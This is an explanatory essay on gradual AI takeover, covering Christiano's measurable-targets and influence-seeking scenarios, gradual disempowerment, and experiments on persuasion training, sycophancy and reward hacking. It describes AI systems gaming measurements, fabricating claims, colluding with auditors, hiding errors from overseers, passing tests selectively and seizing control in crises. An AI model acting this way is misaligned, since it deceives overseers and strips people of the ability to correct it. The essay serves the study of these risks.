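# Gradual AI takeover and whether adoption can be slowed to preserve human influence

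## What a gradual AI takeover is and how it differs from a sudden one

In a gradual AI takeover, people lose control to AI systems with undesirable goals little by little, through years of decisions to deploy those systems. In a sudden takeover, the older and better-known scenario, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people and seizes power before anyone can respond. A gradual takeover may not happen on any particular day. People hand over tasks, then decisions, then the checking of those decisions, and most of these steps make sense for whoever takes them.

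A hypothetical insurance company shows how a gradual takeover could happen. In the first year, its AI system reads each claim and recommends a payment, and a human adjuster signs off. The adjusters nearly always agree with it, so the company lets the system settle small claims alone. Costs fall and customers get their money sooner. A competitor then automates all its claims and cuts its prices, and the company follows. By then the experienced adjusters have left and nobody can read a million files a year, so the company buys another AI system to audit the decisions. The directors now receive a monthly AI-generated summary that judges the claims system by cost per claim and number of complaints. The system may have learned to pay customers who would complain and refuse those who wouldn't, but the summary would still look excellent because costs and complaints would both be low.

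This is not yet a takeover, because the directors can still cancel the contracts, hire adjusters and accept a bad year. It would become part of one only if the same thing happened in most of the institutions that matter, the systems' goals were bad by human standards, and people for some reason could not go back. Evidence for any one of these conditions is only weak evidence for the others.

### Who decides, and toward what ends

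For comparing scenarios, the most useful definition of an AI takeover is a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Both conditions must hold. If AI systems run hospitals and power grids toward ends that people endorse, that is extensive delegation (letting AI make a decision that a person used to make) but not a takeover. A chatbot with terrible goals but no authority is not a takeover either. The definition applies regardless of how fast the change came, whether anyone got hurt, or whether the AI systems are conscious.

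In a takeover, people lose human influence, which is their practical ability to set, contest and change what shapes their future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a similar notion in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They sensibly add that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every part of the system, as long as their institutions let them challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates.

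*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control has levels and always belongs to someone in particular, so the insurer's adjusters have lost control over claims while its directors still control the company. People could also lose control without any AI gaining it. If a tangle of automated systems kept disrupting the food supply, for example, that would be a disaster but not a takeover. The paper also cites Bales (2024), who distinguishes three things AI systems might do: actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). A gradual takeover requires disenfranchisement, while domination may come late or not at all.

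The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, separates passive from active loss of control. Loss of control is passive when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and active when the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. This distinction is separate from the one between gradual and sudden takeovers. For example, systems with bad goals could gain responsibility for years through ordinary commercial success, which is passive loss of control, and only later begin to obstruct the people who try to remove them, which is active. Terminology is not standardised. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, counts both kinds as loss of control and adds that people could also lose control through slow, systemic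 changes in who holds economic, cultural and governmental influence.

### Two ways for a system to end up with the wrong goal

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. Talk of an AI's goals is partly a convenience, because, as Singapore AISI notes, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. In practice, much research therefore asks only whether a system behaves as intended.

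Developers train such a system by repeatedly scoring its behaviour and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The rule that assigns the scores is the training objective, and developers can choose a bad one. If they score a chatbot by whether users approve of its answers, it may learn to pander to each user's opinions. The insurer's system, scored on costs and complaints, learned which people it could refuse without drawing complaints. Researchers call this mismatch between the objective and what people want outer misalignment. It comes in degrees, since an objective that combines many human judgements and measurements captures much more of what people want than an instruction to maximise output does.

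Inner misalignment, by contrast, occurs when a system learns a goal other than the intended one because pursuing that other goal happened to score well during training. Gathering resources and staying in operation help with almost any task, so training could favour systems that pursue these things for their own sake. Similarly, natural selection favoured only reproduction, but it produced humans who care about friendship and music and use contraception.

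Better measurement helps when the problem is a bad objective, at least for a while. The insurer, for example, could start to audit refused claims. But it may not help at all with inner misalignment, because a system that has learned to value its own influence has a strong incentive to do well on the new measurement too.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 recent experimental studies of AI systems, covering eight properties that would contribute to a loss of control. Two of the properties correspond roughly to the faults above. One is reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its scoring, and the other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a goal that fitted the training situations leads elsewhere in new ones. They rated the case for each as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The two studies of reward hacking included a progression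 from simple gaming of a task to tampering with the reward itself, but no study of any property did well on whether its findings carry over to real deployment. The systems reviewed date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review provides limited evidence about those in use at the end of 2026. It also excluded passive and delegated loss of control, so it bears on whether systems acquire bad goals but not on whether people will hand decisions to them.

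### Speed, number and kind of misalignment

Three variables distinguish the main takeover scenarios: whether AI capability jumps within a very short time or grows incrementally, whether one AI system ends up in charge or many do, and how the systems' goals go wrong. Most of the scenarios in the table come from the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Daniel Kokotajlo. The table includes the sudden scenarios for comparison.

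| Scenario | Speed | One AI or many | How the goals go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence | Sudden | One | Bad objective, or some other learned goal |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Sudden | Many | Bad objective: maximise production and exchange |
| Measurable targets (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Bad objective, though fairly close to what people want |
| Good appearances (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Bad objective: make the world look good to human judges |
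| Production web (Critch) | Slow | Many | Bad objective: maximise output |
| Influence-seeking systems (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Some other learned goal |
| Slow start, single winner (Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | Either kind |

"Slow" means only that there is no sudden jump in capability. Progress in these scenarios may still be much faster than anything people are used to, and the ending may be abrupt. In the influence-seeking scenario, systems that behaved well because good behaviour won them more influence could take control during a war or a natural disaster. In Kokotajlo's scenario, one system among many buys more computing power, improves itself and outpaces the rest, and from then on the takeover resembles a sudden one. All of these scenarios count as gradual because the systems gained their positions through work that people gave them.

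The course of a takeover depends on how far the AI systems' goals are from what people want. Systems with measurable targets that are nearly right must keep a wide range of measurements looking good, which takes great sophistication, and the change has no definite point at which it becomes irreversible. Some people might live on comfortably with little say in anything. Systems that maximise output have fewer measurements to keep looking good. Influence-seeking systems, whose goals are unrelated to what people want, need only ensure that people cannot take back control, so the change can become irreversible much earlier.

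Cruder objectives also cause more visible accidents. Such an accident may act as a warning shot, a limited AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger while they can still act. This makes the production web less plausible as a prediction, because the more visible the accidents are, the stronger competitive pressure has to be for everyone to carry on regardless. The influence-seeking scenario partly avoids this problem, since a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop gives little warning. For the same reason, the scenario is harder to test in advance.

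### Disempowerment by systems that do as they are told

Every scenario in the table involves systems with bad goals, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no system had such goals. The paper defines gradual disempowerment as the erosion of human influence as AI replaces people in economies, states and cultures. It argues that institutions have looked after people largely because they needed people's participation, so this erosion requires no coordinated bid for power by AI systems. If the insurer's system does exactly what the directors ask and cheats nobody, the adjusters are still out of work. If the same holds in most occupations, people in general have less bargaining power.

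The line between the two ideas is blurry, because whether a system is aligned depends on whose wishes it is judged against. The companies in a production web might have systems that maximise output as their owners intended, while the combined result is one that no population would choose. Those systems are aligned with their owners' instructions but not with what people in general want, and by the second standard the scenario counts as a takeover. The two ideas still differ in practice, because if engineers learned how to make every AI system do precisely what its operator intends, the influence-seeking scenario would lose its basis, but gradual disempowerment would hardly be affected.

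Disempowerment also varies in depth. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off, as when an automated economy gives them generous incomes but their votes and work no longer change anything. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people lose the means to meet basic needs, for example if machines outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford food. People without influence stay well off only as long as the systems and institutions around them keep providing for them, and they can do little to restore that support if it fails. Some readers will still find relative disempowerment tolerable, and plenty of people today have little say over the institutions they live under.

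### When a loss of influence is permanent

People often delegate decisions and take them back when the results disappoint them. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a gradual loss of influence ranks with extinction among the worst outcomes only if people can no longer take decisions back. They describe four steps to that point: AI takes over consequential authority, meaningful human agency erodes, realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the disempowerment is then permanent. Each step needs its own argument. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

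Their notation separates two things that are easy to run together. Let *H*(*t*) stand for the human agency that exists at time *t*, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Let *F* be some hazardous process, such as a long run of delegation, and *E* the permanent loss of agency. Then

*Q* = P(not *E* | *F*)

is the probability that people keep their agency, or regain it, given that the process occurs. A society with low *H* and high *Q* has handed over a great deal and could probably take it back. The gradual scenarios warn of the reverse, a society in which people still decide most things (*H* is high) but have begun something they are unlikely to undo (*Q* is low). Nobody can measure either quantity at present, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer *H* only as shorthand.

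A piece of their probability accounting shows why gradual routes are easy to miss. Write *X* for any permanent existential outcome, whether extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and *C* for an AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *C*) + P(*X* and not *C*).

The first term covers a violent, sudden takeover, and the second covers a slow loss of human influence amid rising prosperity. Anyone who assesses the danger from AI by looking only for catastrophes treats the second term as zero, usually without arguing for it.

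Scenarios are hard to classify when reversal is possible but would do serious damage. The insurer can rehire adjusters within a year. A country whose army, tax office and power grid all run on AI could in principle go back too, but it would be poorer and weaker than its neighbours for a decade or more. If that counts as a realistic means of restoration, the scenario describes a very damaging mistake rather than a permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no universal threshold for deciding this. They do insist that failure to recover by some date doesn't show that a loss is permanent. A claim of permanence needs a reason why recovery would stay out of reach, and for most of the gradual scenarios that reason is the weakest part of the argument.

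### How the idea developed

Kulveit and colleagues place their argument in a line of earlier work. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks by how they would unfold, and called a future in which what people value dwindles slowly and irrevocably a "whimper". In 2016 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described an "ascended economy" in which automated companies trade with one another and humans no longer take part. Christiano focused on AI training in 2019, with the measurable-targets and influence-seeking scenarios. In 2021 Critch's production web shifted attention from the goals of individual systems to the network of firms that deploys them.

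Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) generalises the contrast between gradual and sudden takeover. The decisive hypothesis is that existential risks from superintelligent AI concern abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms, usually treated as AI ethics issues, can build up until they cross a critical threshold. In her example, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, eroding trust, economic destabilisation and the infringement of rights wear down a society's resilience until it collapses. Accumulative risk is a wider category than gradual takeover, because a society could collapse in this way without any AI system holding power.

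Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection to these accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so depict societies that slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and redirected them. The charge is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies enriched by automation would use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would weaken political resistance. But arguing that opposition would fail is no substitute for studying how people actually oppose AI. Jedlička himself expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, which would make the future less smooth than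 the gradual scenarios suggest but not necessarily safer.

By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

### What researchers thought likely

In August 2020 the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went out to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied, and a summary followed in June 2021. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. On average they gave 18% to measurable targets, 16% to influence-seeking systems and 16% to a sudden superintelligence. War and deliberate misuse together received 26%, and other scenarios about 25%. These figures all assume that a catastrophe has occurred, so the 18% is not an estimate of the overall chance of losing the future to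 measurable targets.

Taken at face value, the averages gave the two slow scenarios twice the weight of the sudden one, which had received far more scrutiny. But the median answers were lower, between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The wording also complicates the comparison, because the measurable-targets item described a permanent loss of "some influence over the future", a milder outcome than the extinction or loss of all influence specified in the influence-seeking item. The survey is dated too, since respondents answered it more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

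Later studies asked different questions, so they do not update those numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured how convincing AI experts find various accounts of the danger. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with specialists in the field about what they expected to happen. Takeover by unaligned AI was still the most common story of how AI could cause an existential disaster, but some interviewees rejected its assumptions, and some were more worried about instability, extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions and gradual disempowerment.

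## How optimising for measurable targets moves decisions away from people

The measurable-targets scenario comes from the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). It rests on the observation that trial and error only works on goals that someone can score. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages on people like Bob and keep the ones that work, without knowing why they work. If she instead wants to help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, she has to understand the question, because she can't quickly measure whether she has succeeded.

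Reported crime and actual crime differ in the same way. A police force can bring down reported crime by preventing burglaries, or by making them so tedious to report that victims give up. Christiano's other pairs are persuading people versus helping them find out what is true; making them feel less uncertain versus increasing their knowledge; raising their reported life satisfaction versus helping them live well; and increasing their wealth on paper versus increasing their real control over resources. The two goals in each pair overlap a good deal, which is why people accept the measurable one as a proxy for what they want.

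Institutions favoured measurable goals long before AI. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between how well society can pursue these goals and how well it can pursue goals that are hard to measure, because machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale. It can search through far more strategies than people could think of, including some they wouldn't dare to propose. People's ability to discuss and plan the future they want doesn't improve nearly as fast. Such discussion still steers society, but Christiano expects it to lose influence to reasoning developed through trial and error.

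When reported crime falls but the streets feel no safer, someone notices and adds victim surveys or hospital admissions to the target. Christiano expects such patches to work for a while. But each one depends on a person seeing that the measure no longer matches reality, and as society grows more complex, that becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then hand the job of choosing better measures to AI systems as well. Those systems also learn by trial and error, so they need a score of their own, which is another proxy. By this stage people have handed over both the police work and the job of judging whether it is any good.

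In the later stages of Christiano's scenario, law enforcement keeps complaints low by hiding its failures and intimidating people who might complain. Companies make much of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and investors who try to do some good with their money are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have succeeded. Millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple target, work against reformers. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while. Christiano concedes that in the short term this would look much like corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. He argues that the problem would eventually grow beyond what existing remedies can handle.

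### Dividing effort between value and appearance

Economists first studied this problem in human workers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom (1991) with showing that agents with several tasks shift their effort toward the measurable ones. This shift can grow even if the agent's goals stay the same.

Suppose a system has 10 units of effort. If it spends *r* units on real value, it produces 4√*r* of it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. It spends the rest on appearance, and each of those units adds *a* to its score. The people in charge see only the total:

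Score = 4√*r* + *a*(10 − *r*)

The system moves effort from real work into appearance until one more unit of real work would add exactly *a*, which happens when 2/√*r* = *a*, or *r* = 4/*a*². When *a* is 0.5, *r* would be 16, but the system has only 10 units of effort, so it spends them all on real work.

| Worth of appearance per unit (*a*) | Effort on real value | Real value | Appearance | Score |
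|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.6 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 22 |

As the system gets better at looking good, its score rises by about three quarters while the real value falls by two thirds, even though its goal stays the same. The example also shows why reform is unpopular. If auditors learn to see through half of the faked value, *a* drops from 2 back to 1 and real value doubles from 4 to 8, but the score falls from 22 to 14. A minister who looked only at the score would conclude that the auditors had done harm.

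The example favours its conclusion by assuming that the system never gets better at real work. If AI also multiplies the productivity of real work by *k*, real value becomes 8*k*²/*a*, provided the system still does some real work and some work on appearances. When *k* and *a* both double from 1 to 2, real value doubles from 8 to 16. People end up worse off only if the system gets better at appearances much faster than at real work. The square comes from the curve chosen here, so only this general point applies elsewhere. Christiano's claim that machine learning widens the gap is about these relative speeds. He gives reasons for it but no measurements, and it could be true in politics but not in medicine.

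### A story in which the oversight keeps improving

Christiano returned to the same mechanism in 2021 with *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which follows it through a whole economy. The story opens with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, choose investments and design military drones. At first people train the systems by judging whether a proposed factory design looks good. Soon nobody understands what the robots are doing or how a design trades quality against cost, so people judge by results. They check whether the products sell, whether their account balances rise and whether their cities survive war games.

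People who judge an AI system by its results have to let it act first. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, Christiano (2023) said that the less people understand a domain, the more reason they have to do what the AI proposes and see what happens. A human manager who could once have rejected a factory plan on its merits can now only reward or punish the outcome.

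Some outcomes are bad. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to report an excellent quarter that corresponds to no revenue. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its communications and make everything look fine. These problems are not hard to fix. When someone later corrects an audit, the developers train the factory on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. The military stops relying only on messages from the city and also checks satellites. The systems learn that early indicators matter only as signals of the real goal, which now includes making sure that nothing looks suspicious a year later.

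However, a system can learn either of two lessons from a penalty. In the 2023 talk, Christiano described a system that disables a server to hide its errors and gets a low reward for it. The system could learn to stop doing such things, or to make sure that no human ever finds out and marks it down. Both would avoid the penalty, and he thought it very unclear which one training would produce. The factory in the story might likewise learn to keep honest accounts, or to collude only when nobody will ever correct the audit.

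Oversight then becomes automated as well. AI systems audit the auditors and watch the cameras in their offices. Human chief executives mostly decide how to delegate, and they need talking points from AI assistants to discuss their own companies. When drones begin to steal and extort, new regulations make it possible to trace attacks to whoever is responsible. The regulations work, but hardly anyone understands them. People know the regulations work because nobody is dying and, by every measure they have, they are healthier and happier than before.

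In the last stage of the story, the sensors themselves fail. Machines plant security flaws in them, cut communications, seize data centres, replace the training data with pictures of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Earlier success in catching and penalising small deceptions leads to this ending, because the only deception still worth attempting is one so complete that nobody remains to correct the record. This is the least supported step in the story, because it requires many systems to defeat many overlapping sensors at almost the same time.

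### What competition adds

Most of these steps could happen without competition. A world government with no rivals could still judge its factories by results, because its officials would understand the factories no better than anyone else. Its auditors could fool it, its sensors could be corrupted, and it could patch the measurements until only machines understood the patches. Complexity is enough to cause all of this if the systems search hard for high scores.

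Competition explains why people carry on when they can see what is happening. Until quite late in the 2021 story, they understand enough to shut the new factories down while experts investigate. They don't, because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. Investors' fear of missing out speeds up the boom, and cities automate their defences because the threat of hostile drones leaves them little choice. A government without rivals could slow the factories to a pace at which people could check them. It might still refuse, because a pause would show up as a loss, and *What failure looks like* lists the appearance of prosperity among the things the systems optimise for. That obstacle seems much easier to overcome than the prospect of losing a war. If so, less competition would give people more time to inspect the machinery but wouldn't make it any easier to understand.

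### Experiments with sales, votes and approval

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested the first part of this argument, that systems trained on a measurable response will sacrifice things nobody is scoring. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models worked from real Amazon product descriptions, biographies of congressional candidates and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two competing messages about each item. Another model then played 20 people with different life histories, who each commented on both messages and picked one. One training method taught the model to imitate the message the majority preferred. A second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou did not reward deception, and they instructed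 the models to stay truthful.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The last two columns show the percentage of messages in which a separate AI checker found misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
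| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone", a material that appeared nowhere in the product description and that the original model hadn't mentioned. The trained Llama was also more persuasive to real people, who preferred its sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

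The effects are less tidy than the paper's abstract suggests, because it pairs one model's gain in votes (Llama) with another's rise in disinformation (Qwen). Most of the absolute changes are also small. Llama's misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a thousand. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of life histories, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not. They also note that real users might recognise fabrications and punish them. The experiment provides decent evidence that the pressure exists, but very little evidence of how strong it would be in a real market.

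Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. For open-source models, choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the most persuasive approach overall, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Yet telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. The models persuaded people by making many claims, and accuracy seems to have suffered as a by-product. That fits Christiano's argument better than deliberate lying would, because the argument only requires that optimisation neglects whatever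 isn't measured.

The clearest effect of training appears in a courtroom game in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). A model played the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey trial records and was allowed to use only the listed evidence. Another model played the juror, and the prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for raising the juror's belief in guilt. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor fabricated about one claim per trial at first and more than six after 100 training steps. The tactics most closely associated with changes in belief included misrepresentation, pressure to believe, false information and plain logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Training also made the models worse at recognising their own fabrications, so part of the increase was error rather than deceit. The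 prosecutor had no rival, which supports the view that this step doesn't need competition.

Approval is a proxy with similar faults. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. Those who got the flattering one were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would be training it to flatter.

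OpenAI did something close to this in April 2025, when it updated the model behind ChatGPT using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. The model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because its standard tests looked good and trial users liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the launch, and then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Patching still worked in this case because people could read the transcripts and see what was wrong, but OpenAI had already let favourable measurements override some of its testers' judgement.

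### Whether AI helpers could keep the measurements honest

If AI makes it easier to fool an auditor, it should also make auditing easier. A second system could look for the trick, and a third could explain it to the directors in plain language. Some of the same experiments support this. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to rate 466,769 claims, more than a human team could practically check. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

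A simulated market gives more mixed evidence. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of real data-gathering tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and had other AI agents choose among each set of ten from the descriptions. The sellers were told only to get chosen more often. Sellers running on each of five commercial models began to advertise data that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the descriptions became so alike that buyers mostly took whichever tool was listed first, and their success on the Amazon tools fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than choosing at random. In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that asked sellers to list only what their tools return made the problem mild. Tang and colleagues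 also suggest that the marketplace could publish records of what each tool had returned, so that buyers could check the descriptions. Both remedies are simple, but sellers have little reason to adopt the first, so someone with authority over the whole market would probably have to require it.

Better detection alone may achieve very little. Wei and colleagues trained their courtroom models to recognise fabricated evidence almost perfectly, but the models still used misaligned tactics about as often as before. Penalties cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but made the models somewhat less persuasive. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, while false and distorted claims were harder to remove. The same AI model judged the tactics in both training and the final test, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning to evade that judge, which is the ambiguity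 Christiano described.

All the successful checks relied on an answer that somebody could establish independently. The court had a fixed list of evidence, Tang and colleagues had run every tool beforehand, and human fact-checkers could look up a political claim. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* includes AI tutors and watchdogs, and for a time the watchdogs' warnings lead to real changes, but later nobody can tell a true warning from a false one. Ordinary auditors always report no problem, and auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people would understand, so people stop listening.

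Whether AI helpers could prevent this depends mainly on whether honesty learned on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. If it does, developers could train an explainer on questions with known answers and rely on it elsewhere, and this scenario would end well before the sensors fail. If it doesn't, the explainer will learn to give explanations that people find satisfying, and their satisfaction is another proxy. Wei and colleagues found that the habit of fabrication spread from the courtroom to house sales and nutrition advice without further training. Good habits might spread just as readily, but that experiment doesn't settle whether they do.

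In Christiano's 2021 story, which he did not offer as a forecast, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He doubted that society would be so competent and unified, and thought a messier version likely, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft much earlier and the means of correcting them collapse. He also suspected that systems might stop optimising for how things look to people and acquire goals of their own, which would usually bring failure sooner. In the story, about three years pass between the first strange developments and the end. That felt a bit fast to him, and he found a much slower version significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. In the 2023 talk he called his conclusions "somewhat speculative", put their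 plausibility at "tens of percent", and said that if the problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear beforehand.

The story also leaves out the large amount of alignment research that people would be doing with powerful AI assistants. Christiano acknowledged this and said a lot would depend on how that research went. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment would not be very tractable, in which case events could unfold as the story describes.

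## How AI systems with hidden aims could gain influence by being useful

The systems in the measurable-targets scenario pursue the scores that people give them. The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes influence-seeking systems, which have picked up some other goal and treat a good score as a way to gain influence. They are much like an ambitious official who does excellent work for twenty years because it gets him promoted. His superiors can't tell him apart from a colleague who cares about the public, because the difference shows only once nobody can demote him.

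Suppose that one of the many variants of a system produced in training seeks influence and understands that a low score would get it altered or discarded. It will try to score well, whatever it wants the influence for, so its scores won't cause training to remove it. Developers then release it because it performs well, and customers give it more work for the same reason. Christiano expects such systems to start by earning money for their owners, helping people feel happy, and giving sensible policy advice so that more people consult them.

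At the insurance company, a claims system that sought influence would be a better product than the one that learned to deny claims from customers who don't complain, because it would pay claims fairly and pass every audit for as long as the directors could replace it.

### Whether training would produce such systems

Christiano admits that he doesn't know how often this would happen. He worries partly because almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to seek influence, while few goals match what its developers intended, so there are many more ways to end up with the wrong kind of system. This counting argument is weaker than it looks, because training doesn't draw goals at random. It changes an existing system little by little, and small changes reach some goals much more easily than others.

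Christiano's reason for reassurance starts from the same fact. A system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple to scheme. At that stage a crude desire for influence wouldn't help it score well, and later training would refine a system that was already aiming at roughly the right thing. But Christiano doubts that this protection would last. Once the system can plan, any gap in its understanding of the intended goal lowers its score. Training would then equally reward a slightly better understanding of the goal or a slightly stronger desire for influence, which would make the system try harder to please its judges.

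A lot therefore depends on whether AI systems learn what people want before they learn to plan around them. Today's language models learn a lot from text about what people want before anyone trains them to act as agents. This is mildly encouraging, but a system can learn what people want without aiming for it.

In 2019, Christiano thought it very plausible that AI systems would seek influence if developers took no special precautions. He thought it possible, though less likely, that nearly all systems would turn out this way even if developers tried hard to prevent it. He did not think the worry depends on the details of machine learning, since engineers who improve an automated company by trial and error could also end up selecting for influence-seeking without training a single large model to do it.

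### Tests that favour whoever passes them

One response is to test systems and give responsibility only to those that behave well. This reduces the share of influence-seekers only if they fail more often than well-meaning systems do. For example, 10 of 100 systems might seek influence, and developers might discard any system that fails even one of ten tests. If well-meaning systems pass each test 95% of the time, and influence-seekers pass only 80% of the time because they sometimes give themselves away, about 54 well-meaning systems and one influence-seeker survive. The influence-seekers' share falls from 10% to 2%.

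If the pass rates are swapped, about ten well-meaning systems survive along with six influence-seekers, whose share rises to 38%. This is plausible because an influence-seeker concentrates on what the testers are looking for, while a well-meaning system sometimes misreads an instruction or raises an awkward objection. The developers would be more confident in the surviving systems even though they had less reason to be. In practice, developers usually retrain a system that fails instead of discarding it, which makes the outcome even harder to predict because a penalty can also teach a system to hide its behaviour.

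Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking AI systems "immune systems", and argues that they work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge over those systems. Testers have such an advantage if they can read a system's reasoning, or observe it when it believes nobody is watching. Once the systems can outthink human testers, the testers need AI assistants, which might also seek influence because they come out of similar training.

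### A violent ending and a quiet one

Influence-seekers would gain little by misbehaving as long as people could repair the damage and switch the systems off. That changes once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. In Christiano's violent ending, this failure comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems break down in conditions that their training didn't cover. This worsens the emergency and exposes other systems to unfamiliar conditions, while frightened people make mistakes too. For example, a cyberattack might disable the systems that balance a power grid. Lending systems might respond to the blackout by cutting off credit to haulage firms, which would stop food deliveries.

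Ordinary software could fail in this way, but in Christiano's scenario some of the systems also gain more by keeping power after the disaster than by helping to end it. They might not need to coordinate, because the crisis changes all their incentives at once. The result might look much like a normal collapse or a war, particularly since some people would probably side with the AI systems. Unlike after a normal collapse, however, people trying to rebuild would face capable systems that they could not get rid of.

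AI systems that seek influence could take control without a disaster. As armies, police forces and ministries automate, their leaders' authority could come to depend on a long chain of machines. A general might then give an order and get no response, and the units he sends to enforce it might also fail to act because they depend on similar systems. Christiano adds that influence-seeking systems could also take over legally or through persuasion, in which case people may never see an order refused.

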